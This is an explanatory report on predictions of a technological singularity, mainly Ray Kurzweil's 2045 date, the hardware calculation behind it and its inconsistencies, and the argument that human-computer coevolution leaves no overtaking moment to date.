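# Predictions of a technological singularity in 2045, and the argument that no date can be fixed

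## What "singularity" has meant and who first attached a year

The technological singularity is a supposed future period of change so fast or so deep that people living before it could not foresee life after it. Most accounts tie it to the arrival of minds more intelligent than any human, either machines or people aided by machines. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, has said since 2005 that it will come around 2045, and his is the best-known date. Other writers expect a singularity but give no year, argue that nobody could give one, or think that progress will slow before one happens. Some of this disagreement is about how fast computers improve, but much of it comes from the word "singularity", which has had several meanings since the 1950s, not all of which describe something that could happen in a particular year.

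### From an obituary to a forecast

After the mathematician John von Neumann, one of the founders of electronic computing, died in February 1957, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote a memoir of him. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about accelerating technology, which gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history, a point after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam gave no year for this and mentioned no intelligent machines. The remark directly follows von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose interest in science. Ulam did not make clear which of the two men chose the word "singularity", and either could have. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every value. Later writers have made the remark sound more definite.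 In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers, Eden (2016) wrote that von Neumann "forecasted" the singularity's arrival, although Ulam had written only of an appearance.

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, gave the word its present use. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry includes a 2001 interview in which he recalled first using "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He then wrote a short column for the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The column predicted, with no date more specific than "soon", that people would create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black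 hole". His immediate concern was writing fiction, because he thought a novelist setting a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

In the 2001 interview, Vinge also said that he and von Neumann both thought technology would bring about an unknowable situation, but that they differed on the cause. He understood von Neumann to think that technical advance alone would be enough, while he himself thought it had to be the creation of something smarter than a human.

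Vinge (1993) attached years to the prediction a decade later in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and listed four ways it might arise: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that does so together with its users, an interface so close that its users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depended largely on hardware, and he based the forecast on hardware's steady improvement over the preceding decades. He acknowledged the writer Charles Platt's point that enthusiasts for artificial intelligence (AI) had been making such claims for thirty years, with the expected date always moving further away. To avoid that ambiguity, Vinge gave calendar years, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

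Vinge reports that the British statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine", able to outdo any person at every intellectual task, would more likely than not exist within the twentieth century, though Good did not speak of a singularity. Among the texts that popularized the word, Vinge's 1993 paper was the first to attach calendar years to it, and others soon followed. In 1997 Damien Broderick, whom the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction also quotes, wrote of an upheaval "around 2050, or maybe even 2030".

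### Kurzweil's two dates

Kurzweil (2005) dates the singularity to 2045 in a passage of *The Singularity Is Near* headed "Setting a Date for the Singularity". He bases the date on a comparison of the computing capacity that money will buy with the capacity of human brains. He expects computers to reach human-level intelligence earlier, by 2029.

The press often confuses the singularity with the arrival of human-level AI. In April 2011 a writer in the *New Yorker*, in a passage reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, described Kurzweil's singularity as the moment when AI "becomes as strong as, if not stronger than, human kind". Kurzweil expects roughly that in 2029, so a reader who takes 2045 as the year machines catch up dates his prediction sixteen years too late. The dictionary's own definition similarly gives, as a special case, the point at which artificial general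 intelligence (a machine with the full range of human abilities) outpaces human intelligence. This report uses "overtaking moment" for the time at which machine intelligence first exceeds human intelligence on some stated measure, to distinguish it from the singularity.

Kurzweil uses "singularity" for something different and longer. In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) defined it as "a future period" in which technological change becomes so fast and far-reaching that it alters human existence irreversibly. According to the jacket of his 2005 book, the central feature is people merging with their machines, and there will be "no clear distinction between human and machine". On that description, people and machines may no longer be separate enough for one to overtake the other.

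Vinge and Kurzweil disagree less than their best-known dates suggest. Vinge expected the first greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and Kurzweil's date for a comparable milestone is 2029. Kurzweil's 2045 date is for a later stage, by which he expects the new intelligence to have transformed human life.

They also differ over how sharp the change would be. In his 1993 essay, Vinge wondered what would follow "a month or two (or a day or two)" after superhuman intelligence arrived. In a later talk, Vinge (2005) distinguished a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning, from a soft takeoff, which takes years, "perhaps even with the exact beginning and end points a matter of debate". He listed Kurzweil's book under soft takeoff, so in Vinge's classification the best-known date refers to a transition whose start and finish people might never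 agree on.

### Three meanings, and whether each could have a date

By 2007 the word "singularity" had several meanings, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, sorted into three schools of thought (Yudkowsky 2007). He attributed to each school a core claim and a bolder "strong" claim, and argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict.

Vinge used "singularity" to mean a horizon past which prediction fails, and Yudkowsky considers this the original meaning. Its strong form rests on an analogy with chess. A person would have to play at the level of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, to know where it would move next, and would likewise have to be at least as clever as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. Yudkowsky named this school after the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole from inside which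 no light escapes, though the physics does not fit perfectly. A reader commenting on the *FAI FAQ draft*, an introduction to the subject, objected that physicists can predict quite well what happens to an object as it crosses an event horizon, and that their theory breaks down only at or near the black hole's singularity.

An event horizon marks a limit for observers outside it, and a limit on foresight likewise depends on where the forecaster stands. Someone in 2040 will see further into the 2040s than anyone could in 2005, so it is hard to give the horizon itself a year. Vinge dated the event that would cause prediction to fail, which is the arrival of the first mind more intelligent than a human being. A forecaster can consistently predict when such a mind will arrive while declining to predict what it would do.

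Good coined the term **"intelligence explosion"** for the runaway series of improvements that would follow once a machine could design better machines. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows when each fission sets off, on average, more than one other. If an intelligence explosion occurred, historians could probably identify afterwards the year it began, or at least narrow it to a few years.

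Good described what would happen once the right machine existed, but his reasoning gives no way to work out when somebody will build one. His guess about the twentieth century was a separate judgement. Yudkowsky adds that the improvements need not follow a smooth exponential path, so forecasters have no curve to extend. Vinge expected the triggering event to come as a surprise, possibly even to the researchers who caused it.

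**Steadily accelerating change** is the claim that technological progress speeds up further progress, so each period brings more change than the one before. Kurzweil's version, the law of accelerating returns, holds that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps build the next. Yudkowsky describes a strong form of the claim, in which progress follows curves regular enough to predict "with fair precision" when technology will cross key thresholds, including the creation of AI.

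Of the three schools, only this one, which holds that acceleration has gone on for centuries, claims it can date the singularity in advance. Acceleration that long has no single date, so 2045, or any other year, can only mark when it crosses a threshold that somebody has chosen.

The conflict between the strong claims matters for Kurzweil's later date, 2045. Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, past the first smarter-than-human AI to say what 2099 will be like. If prediction fails once such minds exist, the forecaster cannot know what 2099 will be like. If such minds speed up research, the old rate no longer applies. Kurzweil's forecast raises a similar problem over a shorter period, since the trend that leads to 2045 passes through the human-level machines of 2029. He could still be right about 2045, but anyone who defends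 that year has to explain why the curve should keep its shape through the sixteen years in between.

Eden finds the differences less deep. He reports that a decade of work on the subject began in doubt about whether the notion was coherent, since authors disagreed even on whether it was an event or a period. He came to think that all careful accounts share three features: acceleration, superintelligence (intelligence far above the human level) and discontinuity, a break with what came before. Discontinuity is the feature a date could mark, and it is also the one in dispute. Eden cites the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence, but sees no reason to rank its arrival above earlier increases in complexity.

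### Exponential growth, doubling time and logarithmic charts

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a constant factor in each equal period. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double. If it starts at A and has a doubling time of d years, it equals A × 2^(t/d) after t years.

Suppose that a fixed sum of money buys one unit of computation today, and that the amount doubles every two years.

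| Years from now | Units the sum buys | As a power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10^0 |
| 10 | 32 | 10^1.5 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 10^3.0 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 10^4.5 |
| 40 | 1,048,576 | 10^6.0 |

On an ordinary chart tall enough for the last row, the value at year 30 reaches only 3 per cent of the height. The line looks flat for three decades and then seems to shoot upwards, although the doubling time never changed. On a logarithmic chart, equal vertical distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. The same growth then appears as a straight line, as the even steps in the right-hand column suggest. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and a line that bends downwards means growth is slowing.

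Such charts appeal to forecasters largely because straight lines are easy to extend. The time a quantity takes to grow K-fold is the number of doublings needed (the base-2 logarithm of K) multiplied by the doubling time, but K can be hard to estimate. Vinge describes a workshop in August 1992 where participants disagreed over how far computers fell short of the human brain. Some put the largest machines within a factor of a thousand of it. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assume, in which case the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion. With the example's two-year doubling time, a thousandfold gap closes in about 20 years and a ten-billionfold gap in about 66, so the two camps would have expected hardware to match the brain in about 2012 and about 2058. Vinge wrote that if the larger figure was right, hardware progress might level off before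 closing the gap, and there might never be a singularity.

An exponential curve also has no singularity in a common mathematical sense, a quantity becoming infinite. It grows without limit, but its value is finite at every date. Some other formulas do reach infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. The usual example is hyperbolic growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. Vinge said he meant the word more loosely, as a place where some regularity breaks down, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite".

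### What the dispute is about

People disagree about whether any event is coming that deserves the name "singularity", whether anyone could define it well enough to recognise it, and whether anyone could know its year beforehand. An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Kurzweil says yes to all three, though the event he describes is a period without sharp boundaries. People who stress that humans and computers keep improving each other can accept that enormous change is under way and still deny that there is a definable moment when one passes the other. If progress is a smooth curve, there is no distinct event to define or date, because no point on the curve stands out. Those who expect machines to improve themselves without people foresee a violent event, but they can regard 2045 as little better than a guess. If progress slows soon enough, the machines on which all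 these accounts depend may arrive much later than 2045, or never.

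## Kurzweil's argument for 2045

Kurzweil derives his date from a trend in the price of computing, an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs, and a judgement about how far machines must exceed human capacity before the result counts as a singularity. The judgement is harder to test than the trend or the estimate. He expects a year's new hardware to match the capacity of all human brains by the early 2030s, and the judgement accounts for the whole gap between then and 2045.

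### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil presents technology as a continuation of biological evolution, in which each stage builds the next. DNA gave rise to brains, brains devised tools, and people now use those tools to design better ones. He supports this with a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, on which the gaps between milestones shrink steadily towards the present. To address the possible objection that he picked the milestones to fit, he also plotted fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same pattern. But people who compile such lists today probably know recent events in more detail than remote ones, and that alone would make the gaps shrink.

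The 2045 date depends only on a narrower claim about price-performance, the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys, and not on that chart. Kurzweil traces the exponential growth of price-performance through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Whenever one of them approached its limits, engineers moved to another, so he regards Moore's law as one part of a longer trend. In 2005 he expected three-dimensional molecular circuits to come next. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he traces the trend back to at least the 1880s and expects it to outlast the transistor.

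Kurzweil accepts that exponential growth normally ends, as when rabbits in Australia multiplied until they reached the limits of their new habitat, but he argues that the physical limits of computing are very remote. He estimates that a kilogram of matter could perform about 10^42 calculations per second (cps, his unit for both brains and machines) without producing much heat. The 2045 date requires $1,000 to buy 10^26 cps. This is far below his estimate for a kilogram of matter, although the gap does not show whether engineers can reach 10^26 cps at that price.

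Another objection is that nobody can forecast inventions. Kurzweil replies that the path of one molecule in a gas is essentially unpredictable, yet the laws of thermodynamics describe the gas as a whole very reliably. Similarly, he argues, nobody can say which company or chip design will succeed, but the combined result of thousands of projects follows a regular curve. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from that of its molecules, whereas the main evidence that the computing curve will continue is that it has continued so far.

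### Why he expects the growth rate to rise

Kurzweil does offer a simple model of why the curve should continue, in the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and t time. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that new knowledge arrives at a rate proportional to computing power:

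V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, and the solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t). This is ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time.

He then adds money to the model. As computers become more cost-effective, people put more resources into improving them. The computer industry of the 1940s consisted of a handful of projects, and by 2005 its yearly revenue exceeded $1 trillion. Suppose that these resources, N, also grow exponentially, so that N = c₃e^(c₄t), and that new knowledge depends on resources and computing power together, so that dW/dt = c₂NV. The solution becomes:

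W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) × e^(c₄t)]

Kurzweil describes the growth of computing power as double exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. The doubling time therefore keeps getting shorter. He reports that computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in mid-century, and every year by 2005.

Kurzweil's preferred model is a double exponential, which is finite at every date. He also considers the equation dW/dt = W^a with a greater than 1, which reaches infinity at a definite time. He rejects it, arguing that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine if matter and energy are finite, and that the historical data fit a double exponential. His model alone therefore does not determine a date for the singularity, which depends on the threshold he chooses.

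The model also treats c₂ as a constant, so a given amount of computing power and money produces as much new knowledge in 2040 as it did in 1940. If improvements become harder to find as the easy ones run out, c₂ falls and growth is slower than the formula implies.

### Where the software would come from

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that hardware capacity was necessary for machine intelligence but not sufficient without suitable software. He expected the software to come from brain science. By his account, the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, and researchers already had models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, including the cerebellum, which contains more than half of the brain's neurons. He forecast effective models of every region by the mid-2020s. He thought that, with the hardware also available, computers would pass the Turing test by the end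 of that decade, meaning that judges conversing with them by text could not tell them from people.

Kurzweil expected scanning to reveal the brain's methods, which engineers could then add to their existing techniques, rather than simply copying a brain into a machine. He expected the resulting systems to match people at recognising patterns while keeping the advantages of computers, such as being able to pass a learned skill to another machine almost instantly.

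AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, examined this reasoning in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). As AI Impacts reconstructs the argument, Kurzweil claims that scientists already understand the brain fairly well, that their instruments and databases are improving exponentially, and that good models follow soon after good data. AI Impacts objects that this shows only that software will develop fast in some sense. Kurzweil does not measure this progress in years or compare it with progress in hardware, so a reader cannot tell whether the software would be ready in time. Doubling a scan's resolution also need not double our understanding of what it shows. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen disputed Kurzweil's claim that this understanding grows exponentially.

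By 2024 Kurzweil was citing different evidence. He credited recent breakthroughs to new algorithms and very large data sets, and pointed to language models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, whose developers trained them on text rather than assembling them from models of brain regions. He also described deep learning, which these systems use, as re-creating the powers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain responsible for higher thought. This progress supports his conclusion that capable software would arrive within a few decades, but gives little support to his original route of building it from models of brain regions. In any case, his calculation of the 2045 date does not include a term for software.

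### The calculation

Kurzweil first estimates the computing capacity of one human brain by scaling up from regions that engineers have imitated. The roboticist Hans Moravec calculated that imitating the retina's image processing takes about a billion instructions per second. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the tissue that does this processing, so it would need roughly 10^14 instructions per second. Scaling up from work on locating sounds also gives about 10^14, and a simulation of part of the cerebellum gives about 10^15. Kurzweil adopts 10^16 calculations per second (cps) to be cautious.

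These are estimates of the computation needed to do what a brain region does. Imitating every connection between neurons would take far more. Kurzweil multiplies 10^11 neurons by 10^3 connections each, 10^2 signals per second per connection and 10^3 calculations per signal to get 10^19 cps. He thinks this much detail would matter for copying a particular person's mind, but not for matching human intelligence in general.

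He rounds the human population up to 10^10, so all human brains together have a capacity of 10^26 cps. He then estimates how much computing capacity the world will manufacture in a year. Spending on computation was more than $10^11 a year in 2005, and he expects it to reach $10^12 by 2030.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity that $1,000 buys | 10^17 cps | 10^26 cps |
| Yearly spending on computation | $10^12 | $10^12 |
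| Number of $1,000 purchases | 10^9 | 10^9 |
| New capacity in one year | 10^26 cps | 10^35 cps |
| Multiple of all human brains | 1 | 1,000,000,000 |

Kurzweil predicts that in the early 2030s, the computing hardware produced in a single year will match the biological computing capacity of all humanity. He says this will not yet be the singularity. He sets the date at 2045 because he expects a year's new hardware in the mid-2040s to have a billion times that capacity.

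Kurzweil compares the machines of 2045 with all human intelligence "today", meaning 2005. He treats this human baseline as fixed, and in his 2006 article he wrote that the biological figures would not change appreciably even with genetic engineering. If human capacity stays at 10^26 cps and machine capacity keeps growing, machines must eventually overtake humans in raw hardware capacity, and he can calculate when. The baseline excludes whatever people can do with the help of their computers, because he counts that computing capacity on the machine side.

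### How far the date depends on the growth rate

These illustrative calculations use Kurzweil's published figures but are not his own. An increase from 10^17 to 10^26 cps is a billionfold, or about 30 doublings. If "early 2030s" means 2032 and "mid-2040s" means 2045, the capacity that $1,000 buys has to double about every five months for 13 years.

Kurzweil's other statements from the same period imply slower growth. On the book's website, he gives a doubling time of about a year, which he says produces a billionfold increase in 30 years. In a 2006 interview with the computing magazine ACM Ubiquity, he again spoke of yearly doubling but expected the billionfold increase in 25 years, which is possible only if growth speeds up. In the book, he concludes that if his estimate of the brain's capacity were a billion times too low, this would delay the singularity by about 21 years.

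The appendix provides a further check, because Kurzweil fits an explicit formula there to twentieth-century data. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then:

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The formula reaches 10^17 cps in about 2026 and 10^26 cps in about 2049. Kurzweil also gives 2049 as the year when $1,000 will buy the capacity of the whole human race. For 2045, the formula gives a little over 10^24 cps, about a fortieth of the figure in the main text.

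| Source of the figure | Years for a billionfold increase | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Book's website | 30 | 12 months |
| ACM Ubiquity | 25 | 10 months |
| Appendix formula, from 10^17 to 10^26 cps | 23 | 9 months |
| 2005 book, on an error in the brain estimate | 21 | 8 months |
| 2005 book, calculation of the date | 13 | 5 months |

Some of these differences are to be expected, because Kurzweil thinks the growth rate is rising and a billionfold increase that begins later should therefore take less time. The last two rows show the opposite. The 21-year delay would begin in 2045, after the 13 years in which capacity doubles every five months, so growth would have to slow down when, under his theory, it should be speeding up. The appendix formula gives a doubling time of about eight months in 2045, which does not fall to five months until the 2080s.

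Kurzweil may be measuring different kinds of hardware at the two dates. He adds that $1,000 would probably buy about 10^20 cps in the early 2030s if people used chips designed for particular tasks and harnessed idle computers on the internet. If the 10^26 figure for the mid-2040s includes the same gains, the increase over those 13 years is only a millionfold, or 20 doublings of about eight months each, which matches the appendix. But on that reading, a year's new hardware in the early 2030s would already have a thousand times the capacity of all human brains. Kurzweil estimates that hardware at 10^26 to 10^29 cps and calls it roughly equal to human capacity, which is true only at the bottom of the range.

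The next table shows when $1,000 would buy 10^26 cps if the doubling time stayed constant after 2032.

| Doubling time | Starting from 10^17 cps | Starting from 10^20 cps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 2044 | 2040 |
| 8 months | 2052 | 2045 |
| 12 months | 2062 | 2052 |
| 16 months | 2072 | 2059 |

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil gives a doubling time of sixteen months for computing power per dollar. This agrees with his figure that, after inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as when the earlier book came out, which is between 13 and 14 doublings in roughly eighteen years. The appendix formula implies an increase of about 220,000 times over the same period. By his own account, the doubling time lengthened from about twelve months to about sixteen, while the 2045 calculation requires it to shorten to five or eight. He nevertheless concluded in 2024 that the world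 had kept on schedule. To reach the original date from a sixteen-month doubling time, growth would have to rise steadily from three doublings every four years in 2032 to almost four doublings a year by 2045.

The other inputs matter less if growth is fast. Kurzweil points out that the forecast does not need a precise figure for the brain's computing capacity. He calculates that if 10^16 cps is too low by a factor of a thousand, the singularity comes about eight years later, and if it is too low by a factor of a million, about fifteen years later. This is a strength of arguments from exponential growth, since even a very large error adds only a limited number of doublings. But the delays depend on the growth rate, and with a doubling every sixteen months they would be about 13 and 27 years. A thousandfold error is also within the range of his own estimates, because simulating every connection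 in the brain would take a thousand times more computation than he allows.

Kurzweil cautiously assumes that spending on computing stays at $10^12 a year from 2030 until the mid-2040s, although he attributes the rising growth rate to people putting more and more money into computing. If yearly spending rose tenfold, the world would reach the billionfold mark a little over three doublings earlier. That is about a year and a half with a doubling time of five months, or more than four years with a doubling time of sixteen months.

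### Why a billion times human capacity?

Even if every number in Kurzweil's calculation were right, it would only give the year when hardware production reaches a certain amount. AI Impacts questions why a singularity, if it is a particular event, should happen when a year's production reaches a billion times human capacity. It finds it unclear why developments in the early 2030s would not be just as disruptive. It suggests the figure might make some sense as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should already have happened. In that case, 2045 would be the latest plausible date, and the singularity could come at any time in the preceding decade or so.

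Kurzweil writes in the book that the computing of the early 2030s does not yet correspond to a profound expansion of human intelligence, but that the computing of the mid-2040s does. If the machines built in a year match all human brains, they add as much capacity as humanity already has, and it is reasonable to think that a billion times as much would make a much bigger difference. He does not explain why a thousand or a million times as much would be too little.

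The choice greatly affects the date. At the five-month rate his figures imply, yearly production would reach a thousand times human capacity in about 2036 and a million times in about 2041. At the sixteen-month rate, it would reach a thousand times in 2045, a million times in 2059 and a billion times in 2072. Someone who accepted the slower rate could still defend 2045 by arguing that a thousand times human capacity is enough.

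On the book's website, Kurzweil gives a different criterion. He writes that machines that can modify their own designs will improve in ever faster cycles, and that the singularity will come when technical progress is too fast for unenhanced people to follow. This is closer to an event that people could recognise, and it explains why the machines of the early 2030s might not be enough, since self-improvement would need time to accelerate. The date would then depend on how quickly machines can redesign themselves. The hardware calculation does not estimate that speed, so it cannot show that the two criteria will be met in the same year.

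AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil counts the computing capacity manufactured in one year, when the natural comparison with living brains would be all the computers in use that year. It regards this as a minor gap, because the two amounts are probably similar if hardware lasts only a few years. Even if nobody ever discarded a machine, all existing computers together would have less than twice the capacity of the newest year's purchases, assuming that yearly spending is constant and the capacity it buys doubles each year. Counting them all would bring the date forward by at most a year. If capacity doubled every sixteen months instead, the correction would be less than two years, which is small compared with the uncertainty over the growth rate.

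Kurzweil argues that machines with the same capacity as people would have the advantage, because they would run at full capacity all the time, share what they learned and remember it accurately, whereas people use their brains poorly. AI Impacts replies that having some advantages does not necessarily make machines better overall. A machine might remember everything and still be worse at deciding what to investigate, and counting calculations per second would not show this.

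### From a billionfold to a millionfold

Kurzweil has dated the singularity to 2045 since 2005, but he has described what will happen then in several ways. He calculated that the machine intelligence manufactured in a single year would be a billion times greater than all human intelligence in 2005. Even at that time he used other multiples, and on the same website he imagines a future civilization with its intelligence multiplied "trillions-fold".

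In later interviews, Kurzweil usually speaks of people expanding their own intelligence. In an undated Big Think interview, *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he forecasts that the intelligence of human-machine civilization will have grown a billionfold by 2045. An undated article, *Ray Kurzweil's predictions*, quotes him as saying that humans will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold "by merging with the intelligence we have created". He gave a smaller figure in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*, where he expected people to multiply their intelligence "many millions fold" by 2045.

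Kurzweil also uses the smaller figure in his 2024 book. In the introduction, he defines the singularity as people merging with AI and gaining millions of times the computing power of their biology. He expects devices in the 2030s to connect the upper layers of the neocortex to computers elsewhere, at first giving people thousands of times the capacity of their biological brains, and many millions of times by 2045. He writes that AI would then be an extension of people, not their competitor. In a TED talk the same year, reported by the trade publication NAB Amplify, he spoke of a millionfold expansion by 2045, with microscopic robots making the connection to the brain.

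The merger of brains and computers was already central to Kurzweil's 2005 description, but he calculated the date from the price of computing, the amount of money spent on it and the number of human brains. That calculation does not depend on anyone ever connecting a computer to a brain.

The newer description uses a smaller multiple, a million instead of a billion, but the two figures do not quite measure the same thing. Kurzweil originally compared a year's output of machines with the whole human population, and he now compares an enhanced mind with the biological brain it started from. If the figures were comparable, the change would remove about ten doublings, or 13 years at the sixteen-month rate. That would offset part of the slower growth, but the same rate would still give 2059 if a year's hardware first matched all human brains in 2032.

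In another respect, the newer description is harder to fulfill, because computing capacity can grow enormously without expanding anyone's mind. For people to become millions of times more intelligent by 2045, engineers would also have to build safe, fast connections to the brain, surgeons or microscopic robots would have to install them, and large numbers of people would have to want them. The trend in calculations per dollar cannot be used to predict when any of those steps will happen. To justify the year 2045, Kurzweil refers readers of the 2024 book to the long-term trends he set out in 2005.

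## The argument that people and computers improve together, so no overtaking moment can be dated

Kurzweil's calculation holds human capacity fixed while machine capacity grows. But people do much of their intellectual work with computers, including the design of better computers, which then help them do more. According to the feedback-loop argument, this mutual improvement means that there is no moment at which machines overtake people, and therefore no year to predict.

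### The argument in five steps

1. People build better computers, with the help of the computers they already have.
2. Better computers make people more capable.
3. "Human intelligence" is therefore a moving quantity, and at any date it already contains a contribution from machines.
4. For machines to overtake people, there must be two separate quantities, one human and one machine, that somebody can measure on the same scale.
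5. There are no such quantities, so there is no clean comparison and no year in which one passes the other.

Hardly anyone disputes steps 1 and 2 in general terms. Step 3 is partly a decision about what to count as human. People who make the argument usually leave step 4 unstated, although the conclusion depends on it.

Chip design is a clear example of computers helping people build better computers. *When Machines Improve Machines* (Vinding, 2020) quotes a description of Intel, where large teams of people and computers design each new generation of processors. Faster chips allow better simulations, and design software takes over more of the work of the hundreds of engineers on each chip. According to the same passage, Google's growth has slowed in percentage terms, so a company can improve its own tools for years without runaway growth.

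Tim Tyler argues in *Against The Singularity* that computers already do an enormous share of chip design, so the two-year doubling of computing speed was never the pace of people working alone. He is objecting to a familiar argument, which assumes that speed doubles every two years while people do the research. According to that argument, once machines as capable as people take over, they double their speed in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on towards infinity. If Tyler is right, there may be no clean switch from human research to machine research.

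No single text seems to contain the whole argument, but *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post by Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, comes closest. Altman suggested that people had stopped saying "singularity" partly because the word implies a single moment, whereas the merging of people and machines looked gradual. He wrote that "we are already in the phase of co-evolution", in which AI systems change people, people improve the systems, and the systems work out how to build better chips.

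But Altman still expected superhuman AI unless humanity destroyed itself first. His examples also don't support step 2, since they are about phones and social media feeds directing what people do and feel, and in a footnote he complains that his own attention span has shrunk. People can be in a loop with computers without becoming more capable. He came closer to step 2 in May 2026, when he wrote, as The Nation (2026) reports, that OpenAI wanted its tools to "augment and elevate people", though he was stating an aim rather than a finding.

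### Where the steps come from

The idea that computers could raise human ability is nearly as old as computing. In 1957 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours. He reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. Once, he spent several hours putting six sets of experimental results into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see how they were related. He concluded that machines could do most of this preparatory work better than people, and that a close partnership would achieve far more than a person alone. He was the only subject, and he admitted that he might not be typical.

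Vinge called this route "intelligence amplification" in his 1993 paper and treated it as a second way to reach the singularity, alongside building AI. He thought it was already happening, mostly without the people responsible recognising it. He estimated that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test. He also expected amplification to be easier than building AI, because it starts from human minds and does not require anyone to work out first what a mind is.

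Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer, studied people and their tools in combination. The abstract of his report for the US Air Force, *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), describes a system made up of an individual and his tools, concepts and methods. His laboratory then tried to make people and computers improve together. *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* describes a computer that served the laboratory's staff full time through twelve display consoles, ten of them normally in staff offices. This design suited what the group called its "bootstrapping" experiment, in which the researchers used the system for their own work of improving such systems.

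The most developed recent version comes from Edward Ashford Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In the FUTURES Podcast interview *Coevolution of Humans and Machines w/ Edward A. Lee*, he says that he writes software many times faster than he did ten years earlier because his tools guide his thinking and show him how to construct the code. He observes that machines already teach people to program, whereas some people worry that machines will learn to program themselves. In *The Coevolution*, a summary of his 2020 book, Lee argues that human culture and technology are evolving together and may be approaching obligate symbiosis, in which neither partner can live without the other.

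Licklider also gave an early version of step 3. He expected the contributions of people and equipment to blend so completely in many operations that analysts would have trouble separating them. In his example, a person and a computer both find precedents relevant to a decision, and the computer then recommends what the person already thought best. But he expected the contributions to be partly separable in other operations, where people would set the goals and judge the results.

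The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued for a stronger form of step 3 in "The Extended Mind" (1998). They imagined a man with memory loss who writes everything he learns in a notebook and consults it constantly. They argued that the notebook does for him what memory does for other people, and so is part of his mind. Lee tells a similar story about the physicist Richard Feynman. When a historian called Feynman's notes a record of his thinking, Feynman insisted that the notes were the thinking itself, which he had done on the paper and in his brain together.

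If that is right, a person's intelligence has always extended beyond the brain, and computers are only the latest addition to it. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the possibility that using AI to enhance people will further dissolve the idea of a neatly defined single person. However, Clark and Chalmers did not discuss when machines might overtake people. A notebook can be part of a man's mind because he depends on it and trusts it, but it does not follow that a data centre working unattended is part of anyone's mind.

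Several people who supplied the argument's premises rejected its conclusion. Licklider conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. Vinge predicted dates for superhuman intelligence in the same paper in which he recommended intelligence amplification. In *Licklider 1960*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2023) reads Licklider as saying that amplification may be a temporary stage before full automation, though one long enough to be worth planning for.

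### Three different conclusions

People who make the feedback-loop argument often switch between three claims that depend on different premises: that human and machine intelligence cannot be told apart, that machines will never overtake people, and that machines will overtake people at a time nobody can predict.

| Conclusion | Are there two separate quantities? | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
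| The two cannot be told apart | No | The contributions of people and computers blend in the tasks that matter |
| They never cross | Yes | Each improves the other, and people gain enough from computers to stay ahead permanently |
| They cross at an unpredictable time | Yes | Each improves the other, and the date depends on rates that nobody can measure well enough |

The first conclusion does not depend on people and computers improving each other. Their contributions could be impossible to separate even if people relied completely on computers and had no part in improving them. The first conclusion is also incompatible with the other two, because if nobody can distinguish human from machine intelligence even in principle, it makes no sense to say that people will stay ahead or that computers will overtake them by surprise.

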